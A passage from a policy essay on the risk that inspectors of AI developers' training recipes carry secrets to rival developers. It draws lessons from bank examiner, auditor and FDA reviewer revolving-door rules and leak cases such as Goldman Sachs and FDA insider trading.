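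In August, Bansal emailed Jiampietro a draft framework that Fed examiners used to assess how banks manage risk. Bansal described it as highly confidential and asked him not to pass it on. Three days later, Goldman gave another bank a presentation that included material copied or paraphrased from the framework.

The next leak was about Bank A's own confidential rating. Regulators give every bank such a rating, and a poor management score can make it harder to get a merger approved. On 23 September, after dinner with former Fed colleagues, Bansal told Jiampietro that Bank A's management score would not improve. Jiampietro shared this with others at Goldman the next day, when Bank A was due to meet its regulators and hear the result.

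Bansal's main source was Jason Gross, a friend at the New York Fed. Bansal obtained about 35 documents from Gross on about 20 occasions, according to BloombergQuint's *Former Goldman Sachs Banker Barred From Industry Over Fed Leak*. The leaks ended after Bansal circulated a confidential Fed analysis during an internal conference call on 26 September. Goldman's legal and compliance staff investigated, and the firm dismissed Bansal and Jiampietro a week later.

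Bansal and Gross received light criminal sentences. Bansal pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft and received two years' probation, a $5,000 fine and 300 hours of community service, according to Wealth Professional's *Two years' probation after man's reputation was "trashed on the internet"*. Gross pleaded guilty to the same offence and received a year's probation and community service. In November 2015 the Federal Reserve Board permanently barred Bansal from banking.

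Jiampietro contested the Board's case for years. He said he had never opened the attachments or read the pile of Fed documents that Bansal left on his desk, and he testified that he did not ask how Bansal had learned the rating. In 2021 the judge found that he had committed misconduct over the draft framework and the rating, but left his culpability for a hearing. Jiampietro accepted a permanent ban from banking in April 2022, the Federal Reserve Board announced. He had earlier been a senior adviser at another bank regulator and knew that such ratings were secret, but that experience did not make him careful with government information.

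Goldman settled with New York's financial regulator for $50 million and accepted a three-year ban on some advisory work (American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case*). In August 2016 the Federal Reserve Board fined it another $36.3 million. The two penalties totaled about 17,000 times Bansal's criminal fine. They gave other banks a strong reason to watch what new recruits from regulators bring with them, and a bank can watch its own staff more easily than a regulator can watch its former staff.

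That approach works only if the employer does not want the secrets. Goldman's compliance staff acted within days of the conference call, whereas at KPMG the senior people responsible for audit quality were using the stolen lists. Both cases left a trail of emails, phone calls and copied files, which remembered secrets do not, so known cases probably give a misleading picture of how secrets usually leak.

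### The one-year rules and what they leave open

Both of the American cooling-off rules that Charnock and colleagues cite leave large gaps. Congress passed the first, Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 206, in the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107-204* (2002), bars a firm from auditing a company if someone who took part in the firm's audit of that company during the year before the new audit began has become the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer, or taken an equivalent post.

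The statute therefore restricts the audit firm, not the person who moves. A company can hire its former auditor as finance chief immediately, but it then has to find another audit firm. This gives both the company and the audit firm a reason to delay the appointment, and nobody has to prove that the former auditor did anything wrong.

According to FindLaw, SEC rules extended this to any "financial reporting oversight" position at the client. The rules cover the lead partners and anyone else who did more than a minimal amount of work on the audit. But an auditor could still immediately become the client's head of sales or the finance chief of its main competitor.

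Congress passed the other rule, 12 U.S.C. 1820(k), in 2004, after the lead federal examiner of Riggs Bank went to work for the bank, which failed to report suspicious transactions. The Fed's version, *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to anyone who was a bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months at the Fed. For a year after leaving, they may not knowingly take pay from that bank or a company that controls it. The penalty can be a fine of up to $250,000, removal from the job with a ban from banking for up to five years, or both.

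The reach of the post-employment restriction depends on who counts as a senior examiner. The Federal Reserve Board widened its definition in November 2016, which more than doubled the number of people covered. Its inspector general was still asking for a clear definition in *The Board Should Finalize Guidance to Clearly Define Those Considered Senior Examiners* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2020). The Federal Reserve Board's *Revised Special Post-Employment Restriction for Senior Examiners and Work Paper Reviews* (2021) then defined a senior examiner as one who has a continuing leadership role at one bank or group and expects to spend more than 70% of their working time on it for at least two consecutive months.

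| | Section 206, with the SEC's rules | Senior examiner rule, as the Fed applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Audit team members who did more than minimal work | Examiners who lead the supervision of one bank |
| Restricted jobs | Posts overseeing the audited company's financial reports | Any paid work for the bank or its controlling company |
| Length | About a year | One year |
| Who faces the penalty | The audit firm, which loses the client | The examiner |
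| Junior staff | Mostly covered | Exempt |
| Job at a competitor | Allowed | Allowed |

The Fed's definition exempts an examiner who leads the supervision of several unrelated banks at once. This makes some sense if the worry is that an examiner will grow too close to one bank. But under the same test, an AI inspector who leads inspections at three developers could join any of them the next day, having seen the training recipes of all three.

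The rule also restricts the wrong employer in a case like Bansal's, because it doesn't cover jobs at firms that advise the examined bank. It counts someone as a consultant only if they work directly on matters for the bank or on its behalf. An AI inspector could similarly join an investor in a rival developer, or a contractor that designs the rival's training tasks, without being employed by the rival.

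The 2021 guidance adds a check that also applies to junior examiners. If an examiner takes a job at a bank they examined in the previous 12 months, independent staff must review the examiner's working papers within about 60 days. The reviewers look for signs that the examiner went easy on the bank to improve their chances of a job, for example by dropping a proposed criticism without good reason. An AI inspection body could do the same by having someone reread the training logs that a departing inspector had cleared. This might catch a softened finding, but it would not stop the inspector from taking remembered confidential information to the new employer. The Fed's review also applies only when an examiner joins a bank they examined, so a move to a rival they had not examined would not trigger it.

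### Whether future jobs make inspectors softer

The usual argument for such rules is that inspectors who hope to work for a firm they inspect will soften their findings. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, who led the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the financial crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated. The opposing theory is that employers want people with proven skill, so an ambitious inspector has a reason to be thorough and even tough.

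*The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) is the best-known test of the two theories at the SEC, and calls them "rent seeking" and "human capital". It traces the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007, and compares three outcomes: how much the SEC recovered relative to investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant.

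On the whole, the results favoured the human capital theory. SEC lawyers who later joined private firms that defend clients against the agency tended to be more aggressive, as Treasury & Risk (2012) reported from an early version of the study. This is plausible, because a law firm may well prefer to hire the opponent who won. Lawyers based in Washington, however, showed some signs of softness.

However, the sample includes only cases that reached litigation, and a lenient regulator can do much of the damage by never bringing a case. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, examined how the study measured lawyers' incentives. These are hard to measure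 because a lawyer may go easy on a firm in the hope of a job and never get one.

Bank regulators' careers also give some support to the theory that banks hire regulators for their expertise rather than to reward leniency. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) used a large sample of publicly available CVs to track federal and state regulators, and compared movements in and out of regulation with the number of enforcement actions in each state. More regulators should leave for banks when enforcement is weak if banks reward leniency, but when enforcement is strong if banks want people who understand the rules.

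When enforcement was intense, more regulators left for the private sector, but the number of people joining the regulators rose by more. Lucca and colleagues concluded that this pattern does not fit a "quid pro quo" and is consistent with "regulatory schooling", in which regulators gain knowledge of complicated rules that they can later sell. Schooling could still tempt regulators to make rules complicated. The study used statewide averages, so it could miss an individual examiner who did a favour for one bank. Lucca worked at the New York Fed, which has an interest in how people see its former staff.

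Research on the PCAOB suggests something similar. *The Revolving Door between Large Audit Firms and the PCAOB* (Hendricks, Landsman and Peña-Romera, 2022) studied moves between the regulator and the big audit firms, and associated hiring from the PCAOB with better inspection reports and higher measured audit quality afterwards. KPMG's experience is a reason to treat inspection reports with caution. Its inspection results improved sharply in 2016 after it hired Sweet and Holder, but the PCAOB's replacement inspections showed that the improvement was misleading. Improvement in the accounts a firm audits would be stronger evidence that former inspectors had taught it something useful.

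Other studies found the leniency that critics fear. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more lenient towards other firms they might have hoped to join, and the effect was strongest when firms were hiring. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared the ratings that credit analysts gave a company shortly before joining it with other agencies' ratings of the same company. The analysts inflated these ratings, but not their ratings of other companies.

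These results may differ because of who benefited from the decision. A company gains directly when an analyst overrates it, but a law firm often hires an SEC lawyer for their ability to win cases. An AI inspector's most likely future employers include the developer under inspection, which would gain directly from a lenient finding. The studies of ratings and patents are therefore probably more relevant to AI inspection than the study of SEC lawyers.

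Newer research suggests that job prospects influence government staff before any employer makes an offer. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, first circulated in 2022) used pay records for federal employees. Some post-employment restrictions apply only above a salary threshold, and unusually many employees earned just under it. The paper estimated that 32% of regulators in the agencies most exposed to industry gave up about 5% of their potential pay to stay below the threshold. These regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules. If an AI law restricted later employment only for "lead" inspectors, some specialists might similarly avoid the title while doing the same work.

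*Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) called the research on whether departing staff had weakened the SEC inconclusive. Tight restrictions make recruitment harder, because agencies attract staff partly with the promise of a good career afterwards. *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog about the study by Lucca and colleagues, notes that some commentators see the movement of staff as a way to attract skilled people.

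Even the favourable studies are less reassuring for recipe inspections than they look, because they measure whether inspectors were tough or lenient, not whether they took secrets to a later job. An SEC lawyer mostly sells knowledge of the law and of how the SEC works, and using that knowledge harms no particular company. But an AI inspector's most marketable knowledge may include which of Developer A's experiments failed. An inspector could do an honest, thorough job at A, and that thoroughness would give Developer B more reason to hire them.

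### What can pass through a shared auditor

Financial audit also offers evidence on the risk that inspectors will carry secrets between competitors without changing jobs. Auditors see their clients' unpublished plans, costs and forecasts. They owe each client confidentiality, but a client has no good way to check what its auditor tells a colleague.

Companies seem to take this risk seriously. Aobdia (2015), in *Proprietary Information Spillovers and Supplier Choice*, found that companies with more valuable private information were less willing to share an auditor with their rivals. Kang, Lennox and Pandey (2022), in *Client Concerns about Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners*, found that close competitors tended to avoid having the same individual partner in charge of their audits. This suggests that a client may tolerate sharing an audit firm with a rival if different people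 do the work.

Avoiding a rival's auditor shows that clients fear leaks, but it does not prove that auditors leak. Many competitors share an audit firm anyway, because only four firms can readily audit the largest companies and because an auditor who knows the industry is better at the job.

Evidence that information passes between an auditor's clients comes mostly from company takeovers. *Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2016) found that buyers paid lower premiums when they shared an auditor with the target, especially when the same local office audited both. One explanation is that the buyer learned something about the target through the auditor and bargained harder. But *Common Auditors in M&A Transactions* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2016) found that investors reacted better to such deals, and argued that a common auditor reduces uncertainty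 for both sides. An auditor could do this legitimately by making the two sets of accounts easier to compare. Neither study observed anyone passing on a secret, and negotiating with a willing seller is quite different from trying to copy a competitor's training method.

If one audit firm inspected all five frontier AI developers, it could promise each a separate team, as the research on audit partners suggests clients would want. If each team needed three people who can read reinforcement-learning logs, the firm would need 15 specialists. If it had only nine, and nobody worked for more than two developers, six would have to work for two each and would then know the training recipes of two competitors.

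Separate teams would not be enough if someone else read all their work. Audit firms usually have a central office that answers difficult technical questions and monitors quality. At KPMG, this office received the stolen lists and used them to advise teams across the firm. In an AI audit firm, the equivalent office might compare how five teams had judged agentic training. That would make the findings more consistent, but the office's staff would learn more about the industry's methods than anyone at a single developer knows.

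The central office could do most of this work without the full recipes. A team could describe a disputed training stage in general terms, such as the typical number of tool calls and whether the reward depended on finishing the job, and leave out the tasks, settings and developer's name. Reviewers would sometimes need to see more, so the firm should record who looked at what. A warning on the screen did not stop Wada, so the firm should also keep each client's files where other teams cannot open them.

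The pitch to the Spanish bank shows a further risk that separate teams would not remove. Audit firms win business by showing that they understand an industry, and much of that understanding comes from other clients. A partner pitching to Developer B might say that the firm had "seen step-by-step rewards fail elsewhere". With only five developers at the frontier, B could probably guess which one, and would have learned something valuable before hiring the firm. An audit firm that serves several developers should therefore keep people who have read training recipes out of sales meetings, and show developers in advance what it plans to say about AI training in pitches to their rivals.

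## What drug regulation shows

Inspecting a training recipe is much closer to drug regulation than to auditing or bank examination, because drug regulators read how a company makes its product, while auditors and bank examiners mostly read about its money. An application to sell a new drug states the quantity of every ingredient, the manufacturing steps and the conditions at each step. It normally also explains how the company developed the formula, including some of the versions it abandoned. Inspectors at the factory read the records of individual batches and the company's investigations of failed batches, much as an AI inspector would read training logs.

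Drug regulators also see how competitors solved the same problem. In the 2000s several companies, including Momenta, Watson and Amphastar, sought US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval for generic versions of enoxaparin, which helps prevent blood clots. Each had to work out how to copy a complicated substance, and the FDA's generic drug office held all their methods.

### Access to files and ownership of shares

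An FDA application goes to a team of doctors, chemists, statisticians and other specialists, according to the SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2011) against an FDA chemist. The chemists need the formula, while the statisticians mostly need the trial results. Until the FDA approves a drug, it cannot disclose even that an application exists, though the company can. FDA inspectors at a factory can read manufacturing records but generally not sales figures or prices. An AI inspection law could similarly put customer lists and product plans off limits without weakening the inspection.

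One FDA arrangement, the drug master file, would be especially useful for AI. A supplier often wants to keep its method of making an ingredient secret from the drug company that buys it. The supplier can send the details directly to the FDA, which consults them when it reviews the drug company's application, without the company seeing them. A contractor that builds practice environments for several AI developers could likewise send its reward definitions directly to the inspecting body.

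The European Medicines Agency (EMA) relies on assessors from the national agencies of EU countries, two of which usually lead the review of a new drug. This brings in more expertise but gives staff at several organisations access to each file. The EMA publishes many clinical trial reports but generally treats manufacturing details as confidential.

Both agencies restrict what their staff and experts may own. Many FDA employees, and their spouses and minor children, may not hold shares in a "significantly regulated" company, which is one that gets at least 10% of its sales from FDA-regulated products, or one that has no such sales but works only in regulated fields. The FDA gives staff a list of permitted and forbidden companies, and many employees must report their holdings and larger trades every year. EU law bars the EMA's committee members and experts from having financial interests in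 the industry that could affect their impartiality, and requires them to declare their interests every year.

A test based on percentage of revenue would work badly for AI. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, so an inspector who had just read a rival's training recipe might still be allowed to own Google shares. A list naming the developers and their main investors would be simpler.

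### What staff must declare when they leave

EU agency staff must report any new job for two years after they leave (Mezher 2016, in *FDA and the Public Interest*). The EMA's executive director can forbid a job that relates to work the person did in their last three years at the agency. This rule guards against knowledge transfer better than the American rules for bank examiners do, because it depends on what the person worked on and not on which company they inspected. It could stop an assessor from joining a competitor of the company whose file they had read. Its weakness is that the agency decides whether the job conflicts with the agency's own interests, and the company whose secrets are at risk has no formal part in the decision.

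The EMA has not always used this power firmly. When its executive director, Thomas Lönngren, left at the end of 2010 to consult for the drug industry, its board first accepted his plans and added restrictions only after critics objected.

The federal rule that officials must step aside from matters affecting a prospective employer also applies to FDA staff. In BioSpace's *FDA Job Cuts, Key Departures Bring ‘Revolving Door’ Debate Front and Center*, Genevieve Kanter, who studies public policy at the University of Southern California, pointed out two weaknesses in the rule. It works only if the person already has a particular employer in mind, and staff may not want their manager to know that they are looking for another job.

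After FDA reviewers leave the agency, American rules mainly restrict their contact with the government. In *Revolving door*, an investigation for The BMJ, Doshi (2024) obtained emails that the FDA's ethics staff had sent to Doran Fink, a physician who was leaving for Moderna after spending his last three years at the agency reviewing covid-19 vaccines. The staff told him that the law limits various kinds of lobbying contact but does not prohibit working "behind the scenes". Jaya Goswami, who had reviewed Moderna's vaccine before joining the company, received similar advice.

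Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research non-profit, told Doshi that such advice to a company is what makes former FDA staff valuable. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, thought the ethics staff were only doing their job by explaining the law, but the law itself made him uneasy. The FDA replied that working behind the scenes is not necessarily lobbying, according to the BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door* (2024).

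The dispute was about influence over the FDA, but the same gap in the contact rules matters for secrets. A former reviewer who used a competitor's methods at a new employer would do so in internal meetings, which those rules don't cover. Moderna already knew its own methods, so the concern would be what a reviewer had learned from other vaccine makers. Doshi's investigation does not suggest that Fink or Goswami passed on anything confidential.

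### How many reviewers join the industry

The best-known count covers only 55 people, who reviewed new blood and cancer drugs at the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, then at Oregon Health & Science University, searched personnel records, LinkedIn, publications and company websites to find out where these people worked by early 2016. As Mezher reports, 27 were still at the FDA. Of the 26 who had left, 15 worked or consulted for drug companies. The researchers could not trace eight people, so the number working or consulting for drug companies could be as high as 23.

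Of the 55 reviewers, 15 (27%) had moved to industry, and nearly half were still at the agency at least five years after the period studied. BioSpace reported that more than half of the reviewers had moved to industry, but that is true only of those who left the agency (58%).

*Hidden Conflicts?* (Piller, 2018), an investigation for Science, examined 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014. Of 16 medical reviewers who worked on those drugs and then left the FDA, 11 worked or consulted for companies they had recently regulated. Piller also traced payments to 107 physicians who had served on the outside committees that advise the FDA on approvals. After advising, 66 of them received money for travel, consulting or research from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. Twenty-six received $10,000 or less, but 14 received between $100,000 and $1 million, and seven received more than $1 million.

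These committees do most of their work in public, so the payments matter mainly for bias, not leaks. A rule that covers only jobs can also miss large payments. An adviser who kept the same university post throughout would not appear in any count of departures, even after receiving $1 million.

These numbers are not evidence that anyone softened a review. Prasad argued that the prospect of a job may make reviewers more agreeable, but The Scientist's *Q&A* noted that the study found no impropriety. Someone who has spent ten years evaluating cancer drugs has few potential employers outside the industry, whether they were strict or lenient. A later study of political appointees in the wider US health department, described by the Harvard Gazette, found that 54% of those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention left for industry, although most of them did not review drugs.

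To test for bias, researchers have to compare the decisions of reviewers who later joined companies with those of colleagues who stayed. *The FDA Revolving Door* (Yang, 2023) links the careers of 724 reviewers to 1,121 applications, which makes this comparison possible. It would still be hard to separate a reviewer's leniency from the effect of the type of drug they reviewed.

Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, told BioSpace that he had never met anyone who used an FDA post to get a job outside the agency, and that former officials help companies understand the rules. Their expertise is valuable, but his experience is weak evidence that officials don't trade favours for jobs, because those who did would be unlikely to tell him.

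### The departures of 2025 and 2026

More than half of the FDA's senior leaders left within about a year, according to BioSpace's *FDA's Lost Leaders* (October 2025). Patrizia Cavazzoni, head of the drug centre, returned to Pfizer, where she had worked for nearly eight years. Marc Theoret, a senior cancer regulator, joined the biotech company Iovance. Peter Marks, whom the administration had forced out as head of the centre that reviews vaccines and gene therapies, went to Eli Lilly to run molecule discovery and infectious diseases. Rachael Anatol, a senior gene therapy regulator, had joined Lilly the month before.

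Some prominent officials left for positions outside the drug industry. Prasad had called Cavazzoni's move "the core rot in American regulation" before he took over Marks's post. According to CBS News' *Trump administration's embattled FDA vaccine chief is leaving again*, Prasad was to return to his university job at the end of April 2026. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer centre, joined the board of a research advocacy group in May 2026, the Pink Sheet reported.

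Marks's new job is the closest to what an AI developer would fear, because he oversaw the review of many companies' vaccines and now directs work on new products at one of those companies. He may well remember which approaches its rivals tried. But there is no sign that he has used confidential information, and the head of a centre reads far fewer manufacturing details than an ordinary chemist does.

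The review *Rethinking revolving door research* notes that the media focus on senior figures, although lower-ranking staff make more of the moves through the revolving door. The FDA's drug centre lost 1,093 more people than it hired in the 2025 fiscal year, and its biologics centre lost 224, according to Eglovitch (2025) in *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*. These figures don't show where people went, but Kanter expected the cuts to push more of them into industry because there were fewer other federal jobs. The FDA still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026, as Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*.

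An AI inspection body could lose staff the same way after an election or a budget cut. Many people who had read confidential training records would need work at the same time, and barring them from the industry after dismissing them would seem unfair. Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, said in April 2025 that his team was considering how to stop regulators from leaving for industry, but added that it was a "free country", according to Bloomberg Law's *RFK Jr. Taps Drug Chief From Revolving Door He Vowed to Close*.

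### The chemist who traded on approvals

Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist since 1996, worked in the office that assessed the quality of new drugs, where the agency reads formulas and manufacturing methods. Between July 2006 and March 2011 he used inside information to trade shares before at least 28 announcements about drugs from 20 companies, buying before good news and betting against the shares before bad news. He made profits and avoided losses totaling more than $3.7 million.

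The FDA's rules forbade all of this, but the agency relied heavily on Liang to report himself. He traded through accounts in the names of relatives and acquaintances, including his 84-year-old mother in China, and left the trading off the disclosure form he filled in every year. According to the Department of Justice's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to Prison in FDA Insider Trading Case* (2012), the form he signed in February 2010 omitted about $1,040,000 that he had made the year before.

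The SEC investigated the trading and referred it to prosecutors. In January 2011 the health department's inspector general installed software on Liang's work computer that took screenshots. The Department of Justice's *FDA Chemist and Son Charged with Trading on Inside Information* reports that on 18 January the software captured Liang opening an internal document that recommended approving the antidepressant Viibryd, and that within minutes accounts he and his son controlled bought 4,875 shares in the drug's maker. The FDA announced the approval three days later. Liang pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

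A shared database made the abuse easy, as one had at the PCAOB. The SEC alleged that he could see the review records of every drug his office examined, and that he regularly opened them for his own purposes.

### The former official who misled a friend

Gordon Johnston worked at the FDA for 12 years and rose to deputy director of its generic drug office. He left in 1999 to join the generic drug industry's trade association. About ten years later he also became a paid consultant to Visium, a hedge fund firm, and kept this secret from his former colleagues. BloombergQuint's *Visium Insider-Trading Scheme Brought Down by Mismarking Tip* reports that he tricked a close friend still at the agency into telling him about pending applications for generic enoxaparin.

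In January 2010 Johnston learned that the FDA was moving towards approval, and he told Sanjay Valvani, a Visium portfolio manager. Prosecutors said Visium then bought $35 million of shares in Momenta, one of the applicants, along with contracts that would rise in value if the original drug's maker did badly. The SEC's *Hedge Fund Managers and Former Government Official Charged* (2016) put the total profit from Johnston's tips at nearly $32 million. Valvani denied wrongdoing and died before trial.

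Liang traded on the same approval. Mundy and Kendall's *'Insider' Is Charged at FDA* reported that the SEC said he made $85,000 by buying Momenta shares three days before the announcement in July 2010. One FDA decision had therefore leaked through two people with no known connection to each other.

Investigators found Johnston by accident. Raymond, reporting from a later trial, wrote that a junior Visium trader, Jason Thorell, told the SEC in 2013 that the firm was overvaluing some of its investments. Thorell secretly recorded more than 125 conversations, according to FA Magazine's *Visium Hedge Fund Informant Recorded 125-Plus Conversations*. As that case grew, other witnesses cooperated and described the tips from the FDA. Johnston pleaded guilty in 2016. According to Mealey's (2018), a judge sentenced him to time served and ordered him to forfeit $108,000. That was roughly what Visium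 had paid him.

A cooling-off period would not have prevented this, because Johnston had left the FDA more than ten years earlier. As in the KPMG and Goldman Sachs cases, the secret came from a friend who still worked for the regulator. An AI inspection body would therefore need rules on how its current staff talk to former colleagues, such as a duty to record any conversation about a developer.

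### The generic-drug bribes and the industry ban

The Pink Sheet's *Insider Trading By Ex-FDA Official Puts Spotlight On Current Agency Practices* points out that Johnston had once helped the generic drug office carry out reforms after an earlier scandal. In the 1980s the first company to sell a generic version of a popular drug could make a lot of money, and FDA reviewers could speed up or delay a company's application. Some companies gave reviewers money and gifts.

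Mylan, a generic drug maker, suspected that the FDA was favouring its competitors and hired private detectives. They searched the household rubbish of Charles Chang, a senior chemist there, and found signs of gifts from other companies. Mylan took the evidence to a congressional committee in 1988. Chang, who had accepted travel and computer equipment, pleaded guilty in 1989, and so did several others. Investigators also found that some companies had faked their data. One had put the brand-name drug into its own capsules and submitted the test results as if they were for its own drug.

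Congress responded with the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992. The Act requires the FDA to permanently ban anyone convicted of a federal felony connected with the approval or regulation of a drug. A banned person may not work in any capacity for a company that has a drug approved or under review. If a company is convicted of a felony over a generic drug application, the FDA must refuse its new generic applications, for one to ten years if it is a first offence.

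Employers help enforce these bans. Companies must certify with every application that they did not use a banned person's services, and they can be fined up to $1 million for knowingly doing so. Kun Chae Bae, a drug company president who had given an FDA official $10,000, challenged his lifetime ban because he had made the payment before the law existed. In 1995 an appeals court upheld the ban, reasoning that it was meant to protect the public, not to add to his punishment.

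An AI law could copy this quite closely by requiring developers to certify, for each training recipe they declare, that no banned inspector worked on it. However, the American ban normally follows a conviction, so a similar ban would not cover an inspector who used remembered secrets if nobody could prove it.

### Missing cases of stolen formulas

There seems to be no well-known case of a drug reviewer taking a formula to a competitor. Liang and Johnston misused news about approvals, and companies paid the bribes of the 1980s to speed up reviews. In the Jerome Stevens case, the FDA allegedly disclosed manufacturing secrets on its own website. *Corporate practices and health*, a paper on how companies influence health, warns that former regulators can give a company an advantage by bringing it confidential information. But its example, senior EMA officials moving to and from industry, includes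 no proven transfer of such information.

Company employees have taken drug secrets. Wyeth kept secret for decades how it extracted the hormones in its menopause drug Premarin from the urine of pregnant mares. A retired Wyeth chemist helped a small company, Natural Biologics, obtain the process, and in 2003 a court permanently barred that company from using it. In 2018 Yu Xue, a scientist at GlaxoSmithKline, pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal its secrets for a company in China.

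One explanation for the lack of similar cases among reviewers is that the rules work. American drug law punishes officials for using a trade secret as well as for revealing it, and many reviewers stay at the agency for most of their careers. Drug companies have handed over their formulas for decades, although they can hardly refuse if they want to sell their drugs.

The other explanation is that nobody notices. Investigators could reconstruct Liang's conduct from his trades and Johnston's from cooperating witnesses, and Chang's gifts left evidence in his rubbish. A former reviewer who advises a new employer against a certain coating for a tablet leaves no such evidence. Liang's case also shows that the absence of a charge proves little. He worked in the part of the FDA that reads formulas and was willing to break the law for money, but he chose information he could trade on anonymously in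 the stock market. To sell a formula, he would have needed a buyer, who could later testify against him.

If reviewers used a competitor's secrets after moving to industry, those cases could easily stay hidden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 reviewers leave for industry and one in 50 uses a competitor's secret. If each of those 20 transfers has a 2% chance of becoming public, there is about a two-in-three chance that none ever does. The lack of known cases is therefore decent evidence that blatant theft by reviewers is uncommon, but very weak evidence about how often they use details they remember.

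### Where the comparison with AI fails

Even if drug reviewers rarely pass on secrets, that may be because drug secrets are less useful to a rival than AI training secrets. A company normally patents a new drug's active ingredient, and the patent has to explain how to make it. Competitors can read the explanation but generally may not sell the drug until 20 years after the filing date. The law also gives new drugs a period of exclusivity that doesn't depend on patents. A reviewer who told a competitor the formula would often reveal something the competitor already knew and could not legally use.

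Training recipes have much weaker protection. A developer could try to patent a training method, but American courts have been sceptical of patents on abstract software ideas since 2014, and the published application would reveal the method to rivals. The developer would also struggle to tell whether a competitor was using it in a private data centre. Developers therefore rely mostly on secrecy, which a single leak can destroy.

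Drug companies can also learn a lot from a competitor's product by buying it and analysing it in a laboratory. Most of what remains secret is how to manufacture it reliably, particularly for vaccines and other biological drugs. These manufacturing methods are the closest drug equivalent of a training recipe. A finished AI model reveals much less about how the developer trained it, so an AI inspector could disclose more secrets than a drug inspector could.

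A rival that stole a drug formula would usually have to describe its version to the FDA before selling it, and the FDA could then notice that the two applications were suspiciously alike. AI developers currently have no such obligation, so only an inspection scheme that covered all of them would allow a similar comparison.

Former drug reviewers can also work for hundreds of drug companies, many of which do not compete with the companies whose files they reviewed. An AI inspector who wants to keep working on the largest models has about five possible employers, all of them direct rivals.

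AI developers have one advantage over drug makers because their secrets lose value quickly. Wyeth's extraction process dated from the 1940s and was still worth stealing half a century later. Much of a training recipe may be obsolete or published within a year or two, as happened with several of the methods that Amazon and NVIDIA have described. A short delay before an inspector joins a competitor would therefore protect a much larger share of the value of a training recipe than of a drug process.

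## Moves to rival developers and cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period before an inspector joins a rival developer would be useful only if someone could enforce it. Enforcement matters more in AI than in drug regulation because people already move often between government institutes, evaluators and developers.

### Who has moved

Two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had come from organisations that test its models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper on reading models' written reasoning, listed Tomek Korbak at the UK AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining the institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic to work on socially useful applications of its models, which is not closely related to training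 them. There is no sign that any of them took secrets with them. Institutes and evaluators at that time mostly tested finished models, so their staff had few training methods to take.

People also move the other way. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR in 2026, a move Curi reported without giving a name. Jade Leung, a former OpenAI employee, was promoted to vice-chair of the British institute (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher at OpenAI until 2024, later founded an institute that develops standards for AI audits.

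Some people have worked at several kinds of organisation. Bak-Coleman notes that Page Hedley, Guidelight's chief executive, worked at OpenAI, a philanthropy and a Georgetown University research centre, and helped found a forecasting institute. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was earlier a founding adviser at Transluce. A rule about jobs at developers would not cover a link like the one between METR and Transluce, although both now have people inside OpenAI.

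The move that caused the most argument came in April 2025, when Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, to found the start-up Mechanize. The company builds practice environments for training AI agents and aims eventually to automate all work. Critics complained that donors worried about AI had in effect trained the founders of a company that would speed up AI development. In September 2025 TechCrunch reported that Mechanize was working with Anthropic.

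Epoch's staff were not inspecting anyone's training, so the case is not an example of knowledge transfer. But an inspector who had read Developer A's reward definitions could found a similar company and sell training environments to Developer B. A cooling-off period should therefore cover work for a developer's suppliers and investors, at least where that work concerns training.

These are prominent people whose moves attracted attention. Nobody appears to have published a count for AI evaluators like the one for FDA cancer reviewers, so these cases show that people move in both directions but not how often.

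### What the jobs pay

Pay gives inspectors a strong reason to leave. The British institute advertised technical posts in 2025 at roughly £65,000 to £145,000. The ordinary US federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 that year. METR offered experienced technical staff roughly $250,000 to $450,000, a range that overlaps with base salaries at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Shares account for most of the pay gap. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Adding a salary of $400,000 would bring the total to nearly ten times the federal pay ceiling. A few very large awards probably raise the average, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell, but non-profits and government institutes have no shares to offer.

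A large stock award also gives a former inspector who joins B a reason to use what they remember, because they become richer if B catches up with A. Someone on a fixed salary has less to gain.

### What American and British law stop

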